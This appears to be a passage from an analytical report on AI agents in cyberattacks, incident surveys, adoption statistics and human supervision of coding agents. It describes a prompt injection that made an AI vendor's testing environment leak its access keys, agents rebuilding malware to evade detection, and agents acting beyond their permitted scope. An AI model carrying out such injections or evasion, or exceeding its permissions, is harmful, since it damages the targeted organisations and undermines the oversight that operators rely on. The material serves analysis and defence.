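| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, including two university students | Developed tools, used the results and took part in some intrusions | Took data from an education company and a Southeast Asian government agency |
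| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Often set general goals and left the details to the AI | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Built tools and directed a group of agents | Gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Set the scope of each attack | Stole an AI vendor's keys but failed to reach an unreleased model |

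Of these cases, the Russian-speaking operation gives the most reason for concern about use by states. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. They also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic and tried to install malware on the guests' devices.

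Besides saving labour, the agents in this operation checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware. If so, they modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to write new ones. Automated rebuilding makes this defence less useful, but it does not help an attacker whose behaviour inside the network gives them away.

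Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on the hotel method. The account is more credible than the 2025 one because two companies with different records described the same technique, but only Anthropic could see how much of the work Claude did.

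The link to a state is weaker in the Chinese-speaking case. The group ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect public military and government material that matched state intelligence priorities. It also searched for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. But Anthropic found that the operators concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China, which one would not expect of a foreign espionage service. The students may have worked for a state, a contractor or themselves.

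In the GTG-50020 case, a criminal used prompt injection outside the laboratory. The attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which caused the environment to reveal its access keys for several AI services. The attacker used those keys to continue the attack and tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic does not report how many of those attempts succeeded, so the case cannot be compared with the competition's success rates. The case does show that prompt injection can work against real companies, including ones that should know the danger.

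### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters story whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, describes how the attack unfolded, based on Binance's initial report.

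In June an employee who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency, downloaded a software tool that the attackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that an advertisement had placed the malicious version above the real one in search results. Binance discovered the problem, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallet team.

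In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company and met its supposed chief executive by video. The engineer then downloaded code that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.

Nine days later they ran a malicious script from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other. In four minutes they removed 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five internet-connected wallets, and then took bitcoin and other currencies. An internal alert led Binance to suspend withdrawals, but some transfers still went through. Staff had to create new procedures to cancel the attackers' permissions, and the last theft came nearly four hours after the first. Binance's countermeasures froze about $2.85 billion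 in assets.

The exchange promised to repay its customers in full. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element in the Binance hack was the AI tool, which belonged to the victim. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements as a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says none of them required an AI model.

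Similar past thefts support his view. In 2025 attackers took $1.46 billion from another exchange, Bybit. They compromised the laptop of a developer at an outside company that Bybit relied on and stole the developer's credentials, according to Gerut's (2026) account of the FBI's findings. The attackers used much the same method, but there were no reports that they used the victim's AI.

Segal's point that no step required AI does not show that the attackers used none. They could have used a model to write the recruiter's messages, prepare the malicious code or create the fictitious company, and Binance's records might not show it.

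It is also unclear how much the internal tool mattered. The Reuters account does not specify what the tool could do, which permissions it had or whether it chose its own actions, so it may not have been an agent. If it could run commands on other engineers' machines, the attackers probably used it as a confused deputy, much like the procurement agent in the official guidance. If it only helped them search internal documents, they might have reached the wallet developers nearly as quickly without it. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that three security firms are reviewing Binance's procedures. Their findings could help settle the question if Binance publishes them.

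Ownership of the tool matters because it determines who could have prevented its misuse. The requests would have looked to a model provider as if they came from a legitimate business customer. Only Binance could limit which machines the tool could reach and who could use it. Segal gives the conventional advice that engineers should run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, and that companies should promise not to punish employees who report an infection from a job interview.

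Others gave AI a larger role than the evidence supports. A security commentator was predicting an "AI hacking bloodbath" on 30 October, four days before Binance explained the attack, according to *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes the exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as blaming AI for making hacking easier. That may be true in general, but Zhao offered no evidence about this theft, and blaming AI draws attention away from Binance's own failures.

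The headline of Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) presents the hackers' use of AI as fact, but the article reports only that experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) describes thousands of seemingly automated transactions that disguised the origin of the money, but a simple script can do that, so the transactions don't show whether the attackers used AI.

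### What agents added to ordinary hacking

The clearest change is that attacks are faster. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. If a company reviews its security alerts only once a day, an attack like the first could start and finish between reviews.

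These times would be more informative alongside figures for the same criminals before they used AI, because skilled attackers with a valid password could already move quickly. Anthropic argues that campaigns of this size would previously have needed teams of operators, but this is its analysts' judgement rather than a measured comparison.

Agents also let attackers work on more victims at once, although conventional automation explains part of the scale. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. The search did not require AI, because it used TruffleHog, an existing scanning program. Agents are more useful in the next stage, when an attacker has access to dozens of unfamiliar networks and must work out where the valuable data is stored on each one. A script written for one network often fails on another, but an agent can read the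 error message and try something else.

The French-speaking activist's campaign is the best evidence that agents reduce the skill and labour an attack requires. The activist found an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, used Claude to turn it into a working attack and broke into at least four sites with it. The activist also took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform and built a search engine that finds supporters of a political movement by name. For about a month, the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The activist could write a custom scanning program and so was not a beginner, which means the case shows more clearly that agents let one capable person do the work of several than that they give a novice expert skills.

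The methods of entry changed much less. Attackers still relied on stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched equipment, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new kind of technique. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm per victim.

Agents may increase the number of victims by making attacks cheaper. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $2,000 worth of a criminal's time and brings in $1,000 on average, so the attack isn't worth making. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, the same attack becomes profitable. Anthropic expects lower costs to make previously marginal targets attractive. Small firms and local authorities would then lose some of the protection they had from not being worth the effort. The published cases are consistent with this, but they cannot confirm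 it because Anthropic selected them for being unusual.

### State links and the risk of escalation

The operations with the clearest use of AI are not the ones most firmly attributed to a state. In the Binance case, the US government formally blamed North Korea, but nobody has shown that the attackers used AI of their own. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the use of agents is well described, but Anthropic is the only public source for the link to China. The Russian-speaking operation comes closest to having both clear use of AI and firm attribution to a state.

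One influence operation has stronger independent corroboration. Anthropic removed the account of a Russian speaker who used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, and concluded that the Russian state directed the work. The case began with a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. But the operators mainly used Claude to write scripts, contracts and posts, so the case provides little evidence about agents.

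On 31 October, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI blamed North Korea. It attributed the attack to TraderTraitor, the group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft, and published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses the thieves were using. Outside analysts can use the addresses to trace the money, but they cannot examine whatever evidence links the addresses to North Korea. The same day, President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea" (Condon, 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance*). He added that investigators might yet establish that it was.

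North Korea denied involvement in the Binance hack. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the accusation "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). The same statement included a vague warning that North Korea had "issues to reconsider" because of US hostility (Xinhua, 2026, *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist*). North Korea would be expected to deny the accusation whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

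These reactions were a diplomatic quarrel and a financial response. The FBI asked exchanges and other companies to block the stolen funds, and South Korea said it was working closely with the US on the threat. North Korea had increased its weapons tests before the theft, so those tests cannot have been a reaction to the accusation. None of the published accounts of the Binance theft or of Anthropic's cases describes military or cyber retaliation by a state. Secret responses would not appear in these accounts, and governments sometimes take months to impose sanctions or bring charges.

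Much of this restraint may be due to the type of harm. Most of these operations stole information or money, and governments have long tolerated a good deal of espionage because they practise it themselves. Restraint would be harder to maintain if an agent damaged a power grid. In the closest case in Anthropic's report, criminals claimed that, after breaking into an energy company, they could control the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not report that they did so.

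Mistaken attribution is a more plausible cause of conflict than the recorded cases might suggest. Suppose criminals in one country steal an API key from a defence contractor in another and use it to attack a ministry in a third. The provider's first records would point to the contractor, and the skill of the attack might suggest a state. Investigators could correct the error by examining how the attackers obtained the key, but the third country's government may face pressure to respond before they finish.

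## Company surveys and incident databases

Threat intelligence reports describe attacks that a company chose to publish. Claims about how common agent incidents are in business are usually based on surveys, and security vendors paid for many of them. The share of companies reporting an incident ranges from 47% to 98% across surveys.

### The Cloud Security Alliance survey of January 2026

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), one of the better documented surveys, comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing. It collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes and locations. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know they had, and 65% had experienced at least one agent-related incident.

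About 272 of the 418 respondents had an incident. Of these, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial loss. As shares of all respondents, that is roughly 40% for data exposure, 28% for disruption and 23% for financial loss.

The percentages do not measure how serious the harm was. A company that paid someone to spend two days restoring a deleted folder and one that lost $5 million to fraud could both report a financial loss. The Cloud Security Alliance also reports that no respondent reported having no material business impact, which is surprising because security teams also deal with many harmless events. If only 2% of companies with incidents had no material impact, the chance that a sample of 272 would include none of them would be below 1%. Respondents may have counted only events that did damage, or the question may have discouraged them from answering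 "none".

Nothing in the published description suggests that the Alliance drew a random sample. If it had, the margin of error on the 65% would be 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 418), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the true share would probably lie between 60% and 70%. People who have dealt with an incident may be more willing to answer a survey about agents. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 48% would produce the observed 65%, and if they were three times as likely, the true share would be 38%.

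Collecting more responses reduces sampling error but does not reduce this bias. EY (2026), for instance, gives a margin of error of 4 points for its online survey of 500 US security leaders. That margin reflects variation between random samples of the same size, not differences between the people who answered and those who did not.

### Estimates from 47% to 98%

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a few months earlier. Of 445 IT and security professionals surveyed in September and November 2025, 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Chance alone would rarely produce an 18-point gap between two random samples of this size. The one-year periods also overlap by eight to ten months, so new incidents could explain the whole gap only if about a third of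 the companies without an incident in the earlier survey had one within a few months. Some of the rise may be real, but differences in wording and in who answered probably explain much of it.

The highest figure comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), in which 98% of respondents said they had already experienced a disruptive incident related to agents. The 804 respondents were senior managers at companies that were running agents and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Large companies have more agents that could fail, and the question apparently had no time limit, so one would expect a higher figure than the Alliance's. But if nearly every company answers yes, the question does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

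ServiceNow, which sells business software including tools for managing agents, polled cybersecurity leaders in several countries. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*, reports that 88% of UK firms had such an incident in the previous year. The figure was 92% in both Germany, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026), and India, according to Jagran's *भारतीय कंपनियों पर मंडरा रहा नया खतरा* (2026). Neither Kelly nor IT Finanzmagazin gives the sample size or question wording, so readers of these two articles cannot judge whether the difference between the UK and Germany is meaningful.

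The ServiceNow figures on response times have a similar problem. In Germany, 28% of affected companies contained the incident within 24 hours. Kelly gives 36% for the UK, but as a share of everyone polled. If that base is correct, the UK figure is about 41% of affected companies, and the gap between the two countries is about 13 percentage points rather than 8.

*Australian firms race ahead of AI security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports an 81% figure from the security company DigiCert. The figure includes both organisations that had an AI-related incident and those that had only found an AI-related vulnerability, so a company that fixed a weakness before anyone exploited it counts the same as one that lost its customer records.

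| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | Security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Rubrik | 804 senior managers at large companies running agents | December 2025 to January 2026 | Disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |
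| DigiCert | Australian organisations | Published July 2026 | AI-related incident or vulnerability | 81% |
| ServiceNow | UK cybersecurity leaders | Published October 2026 | Agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% |

### Loose definitions and interested sponsors

"Agent-related" can cover an attack on an agent, an attack that used one, an agent's own mistake or a leak from a system that an agent happened to use. The Alliance's 65% figure therefore supports only the claim that agents had some connection with the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* presents agents as the cause.

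Some surveys ask whether agents exceeded their limits, which need not involve a security incident. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a result from the research company EMA that happens to match the Alliance's 65% but measures something else. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, gives the example of a procurement agent that should only research suppliers but sends one of them a real request for a quote. This could embarrass the company or commit it to something, but a short email would often put it right.

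The results of a survey sponsored by Zenity depend heavily on the threshold used to count violations. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions, while only 8% of respondents said that agents never did so. The remaining 39% may have been unsure or may have answered a differently worded question. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but respondents who did not choose "never" were not necessarily saying that violations were routine.

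The gaps these surveys identify tend to match what their sponsors sell. Token Security sells software that finds unknown agents, and its survey emphasises unknown agents. Rubrik's products include tools for undoing agents' mistakes, and Economist Enterprise reports that only 30% of companies have robust, fully tested ways to reverse harmful actions. The answers may still be accurate, since a vendor can know a real problem well. But a sponsor influences which problems a survey covers and has little reason to publicise a result suggesting that its customers are already safe.

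Token Security and Zenity paid for their surveys and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's staff analysed the answers. This reduces the risk of a sponsor distorting the analysis, but it does not help if the questions were too broad.

### Which safeguards companies report

The six agencies want companies to keep a registry of their agents, but estimates of how many companies have a complete list vary widely. IT Finanzmagazin reports 59% for German security teams, while Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) reports 21%. Akto's test was stricter because its question also covered connections made through MCP, a standard for linking agents to tools. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that only 23% of the more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by Rubrik said they had full visibility into their agents.

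Companies may also overestimate what they know. In the Alliance's January survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, so at least half of the respondents must have been in both groups. The two answers could be consistent, because a company that searches properly will find forgotten agents and may then have good reason for confidence. The figures would be easier to interpret if respondents had said whether they were confident before or after the search.

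There is less evidence on identity. In another survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran with the identity company Strata, 18% of respondents were highly confident that their systems could manage agents' identities. This figure measures confidence, so it doesn't show how many agents have their own credentials and how many share a key, which an investigator would need to know after a theft.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 68% of companies review their agents' permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents. An old agent can therefore keep valid credentials for months after its project ends, with nobody monitoring how it uses them. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, which would remove much of this danger even if the company forgot about the agent.

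Monitoring also falls short of the guidance, which calls for checks at every request and logs that agents cannot alter. In the Alliance's survey, 59% of respondents monitored mainly at intervals. In DigiCert's survey, 46% of Australian respondents could not fully trace AI decisions to the models and data behind them.

Human approval is the area where companies come closest to the official advice. Just over half (53%) let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have a person review riskier actions, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% report full autonomy. But when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically.

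All these figures are self-reported. A company that says it reviews permissions may test every account, or it may have one manager approve a spreadsheet once a year. It is also hard to tell from surveys whether safeguards reduce incidents. A company with good logs will notice more of its incidents, so it may report more than a company without them even if it suffers fewer.

### What incident databases count

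Databases of AI incidents contain individual cases that readers can check, but they depend heavily on what becomes public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles and groups those that appear to describe the same event. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or one already recorded.

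The OECD's incident monitor covers three Anthropic incidents in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. The incidents involved six test runs, so the total could be one, three or six depending on what a researcher counts. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for classifying the case as an incident. The OECD classifies cases where harm is only possible as hazards.

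The entry has fields for the industry, the type of harm and the system's task, but none for how much autonomy the agents had or which permissions they used. It lists the task as "Event/anomaly detection", although the models were carrying out simulated attacks. A researcher who relied on that label to find cases of offensive hacking would miss this one. Researchers studying agents would have to read the underlying articles and reclassify the entries by hand.

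Duplicate entries can inflate incident counts. A large theft may produce a first report, an official accusation two days later and a company's explanation the following week. Software that fails to link these articles will record them as several incidents, and human editors can make the same mistake if the reports give different dates or names. Combining the two databases without removing shared cases would also count many events twice.

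News coverage creates a less visible distortion because journalists prefer famous companies and unusual stories. The Australian gym booking received attention partly because it was odd, while a similar error in a firm's stock records would probably stay private. If editors become more interested in agents, recorded incidents can rise even when the actual number stays the same. Late disclosure also makes counts incomplete. Anthropic's earliest intrusion took place in April but became public only in July, so a count made in May would have missed it.

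Mandatory reports could help because they don't depend on newspaper coverage. EU data protection law requires companies to notify a regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. They must describe the breach, its likely consequences and their response and, where possible, give the approximate number of people and records affected. But they don't have to say whether an AI agent was involved, so the totals cannot confirm or refute the surveys. Reporting has also become a concern in Australia, where an OpenAI incident affected the government agency Services Australia. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the prime minister's department produced in response, includes a section on reporting obligations.

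Insurance claims would be a better check on severity, because insurers know how many policies they have sold and how much they have paid out. But insurers would need to record whether an agent contributed to each loss and roughly how many agents each customer used. Even then, the data would omit uninsured companies, many of which are small, and losses too small to claim.

### The missing count of agents

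The surveys are better evidence that agent-related incidents occur than of how common they are. About 95 respondents told the Alliance that an agent-related incident had cost their organisation money. Even if two thirds of them had misjudged the cause, about 30 reports of real losses would remain. Agent-related harm therefore extends well beyond the few cases in the news, but the surveys do not show whether the typical loss is trivial or serious, or how much of it would have occurred without agents.

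An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by, for example, the number of agents in use or tasks completed. The surveys instead report the share of companies with at least one incident. That share rises as companies run more agents, even if each agent is no more dangerous.

In Germany, 54% of companies in the ServiceNow study had between 100 and 999 agents, and another 29% had more than 1,000. If a company runs 500 agents, each with an independent 0.5% chance of an incident in a year, its chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%, the same as the German survey result. For a company with 50 agents to have the same chance, each agent's risk would have to be about 4.9%. The same survey figure is therefore compatible with risks per agent that differ by a factor of about ten.

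Companies often cannot say how many agents they have, which is the denominator needed for an incident rate. Many lack a complete inventory, and respondents may disagree about what to include. In the Strata survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledged that the answers reflected confusion about what an autonomous agent is. If one company counts every chatbot that can search a calendar and another counts only systems that make payments, the first will appear to have far more agents and a much lower incident rate.

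Counting agents would still give the same weight to one that prepares a monthly report as to one that handles 10,000 customer requests a day. Incidents per task would be a better measure, preferably broken down by what the agent could read, change or spend. Researchers would also need the error and fraud rates for employees or conventional software doing the same work. If staff sent 1 payment in 1,000 to the wrong account and an agent sent 1 in 2,000, the agent would be the safer choice even though it would cause incidents every year in a large company.

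## Adoption statistics and usage records

Official statistics could supply part of that missing count, but most count firms that use any kind of AI, without separating out agents. AI companies' usage records do cover agents, but each company has records only for its own customers.

### How the definition of use changes the figure

In September 2025, about 10% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In November the figure was 17.3%. The Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, explains that the Bureau had changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements, for example, would count as a user only under the new wording.

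By 1 November 2026 the share had reached 25.0%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share had risen by 7.3 points in about two months, mostly because of the new question, and then by another 7.7 points over the following year.

The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term and 24.2% in the first with the new one, so the change seems to have made little difference.

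Other sources give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with a McKinsey survey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

| Source | Businesses covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
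| Census Bureau, September 2025 | US businesses with employees | AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | 10% |
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's US customers | A payment for an AI product or service that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, as reported by executives | 69% |
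| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the difference comes from which businesses each source covers. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but its data come from Ramp and cover only Ramp's customers. Payment records also omit free tools and include unused subscriptions.

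The Census survey is the best guide to AI use in ordinary US businesses, although only about 10% of those asked respond. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from about 117,000 businesses. Over the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The 18% figure is more useful for estimating how many organisations need to secure an AI system, and the 32% figure for estimating how many people work for those organisations.

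That winter, businesses' plans implied a share of 22% within six months. The actual share in June and July 2026 was between 20.6% and 21.8%, so short-term forecasts based on such plans deserve some trust.

### Differences by firm size, sector and country

Large US firms use AI most, but firms with one to four employees are slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nine. In Willison's averages for the 12 weeks to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four and 21.1% of those with five to nine. AI use varies about as much by sector as by size. In May, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

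The gap between large and small firms is wider in OECD countries, where 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used AI in 2025 (OECD, 2026). *SME AI adoption gap widens*, published by ICSB, an association for small-business research, reports that between 2023 and 2025 the share of firms using AI in these countries rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large ones. The gap grew from 23 to 35 percentage points but narrowed in relative terms, with large firms going from 4.3 to 3.0 times as likely as small ones to use AI.

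Rates differ even more between countries. In 2025, 42% of Danish businesses used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share for the second half of 2025 at 24.7% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 14.1% in the Global South. Its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) put the shares at 27.5% and 15.4%. The gap widened by 1.5 percentage points, while the ratio barely changed. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. The US was 21st with 31.3%, although its companies make most of the leading agents.

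### How many of these users have agents

*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) surveyed 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 OECD countries. It found that 61% used AI, and that 76% of those users relied on ready-made tools for isolated tasks. Only 8.6% combined complex and tailored systems, a category that includes agents. If that percentage also refers to firms using AI, about 5% of all the firms surveyed were in this group, and some of them may not have had agents. The sample came from businesses that sell or work through digital platforms, so the share among all small firms is probably lower.

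By contrast, 62% of the companies in McKinsey's 2025 survey were at least experimenting with agents. The survey's larger companies and looser definition probably explain much of the difference. A country's general AI figures are not a count of its agents.

The amount of use also varies widely among AI users. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Anthropic also sampled almost a million agent actions from its API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field exceeded a few percent. The sample overstates coding's share of agents, because a coding agent may take dozens of actions in one task, but it suggests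 that most industries had little experience with agents in early 2026.

### How much autonomy agents get in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) includes the same sample and also examines how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the moment the agent stops.

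Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or did too much (17%). An interruption is therefore weak evidence that a user was watching for danger. It also comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.

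Long unsupervised work was possible but still rare, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

In the API sample, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. At least a quarter of the actions therefore had no human involvement that Anthropic could see, although a customer's staff may have checked the results later. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, which are harder to supervise step by step. At a rate of 0.8%, a service that takes a million actions a day would take 8,000 irreversible ones, though many would be ordinary emails.

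By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

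Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure. They stopped 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even fresh reviewers missed most of them. Human review would have added little to the automated check, since people caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. The testers were not protecting their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it wants customers to let its agents run for longer. But the gap is too large to dismiss. People seem to pay more attention to plans, since users rejected 39% of those Claude presented. This supports the "flight plan" approach described earlier.

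Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Cursor, a rival coding product, reports that its own automated review interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of the chats it covers. For many coding agents, software now does most of the checks that official guidance assigns to people.

### What developers disclose about safety

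A company that gives an agent this much freedom needs to know how well the developer has tested it. The latest AI Agent Index found no published internal safety results for most agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only 4 of the 30 products. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because the tools and permissions that make an agent risky are added later.

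Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and substantive comments covered only 4 of the 30 agents, according to the AI Agent Index website. Poor disclosure leaves small firms less able to protect themselves, because they usually have to accept standard terms and rely on public information, while a large bank can demand test results before it signs a contract.

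### Whether early or late adoption is riskier

Some people argue that fast adopters are exposed to attacks first, because each new agent adds credentials, connections and text that an attacker can exploit. The procurement scenario and the injection tests support this mechanism. The evidence on how often such attacks happen is much weaker, since the company surveys do not measure incidents per agent. Bianchini and colleagues found that 22% of small firms had suffered a digital security breach, but their published summary does not compare firms that use AI with firms that don't.

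Waiting to adopt agents also gives a firm limited protection. The firm has no agent of its own that could be hijacked or overstep, but other people's agents can still harm it. The hotel Wi-Fi companies and drone suppliers in Anthropic's espionage case were targets because of their customers and products, and nothing suggests that they would have been safer without agents of their own.

Late adopters may benefit from others' earlier mistakes. A firm that first installed Claude Code in September 2026 got the automated check by default, while one that started a year earlier had to approve each command or turn off the approval requests. But late adopters still lack experience. In Anthropic's June study, sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and expert users. The study measured completed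 work rather than security, so it supports only the general point that having the latest product does not make up for inexperience with the task.

Companies have so far reported little evidence for the opposing argument, that slow adopters will lose income. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of firms in the Census survey reported no effect on their number of employees. Employment is an incomplete test, because a firm can earn more with the same staff.

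The executives forecast that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. The forecast predates the much more capable models of the past few months, so it may be too low.

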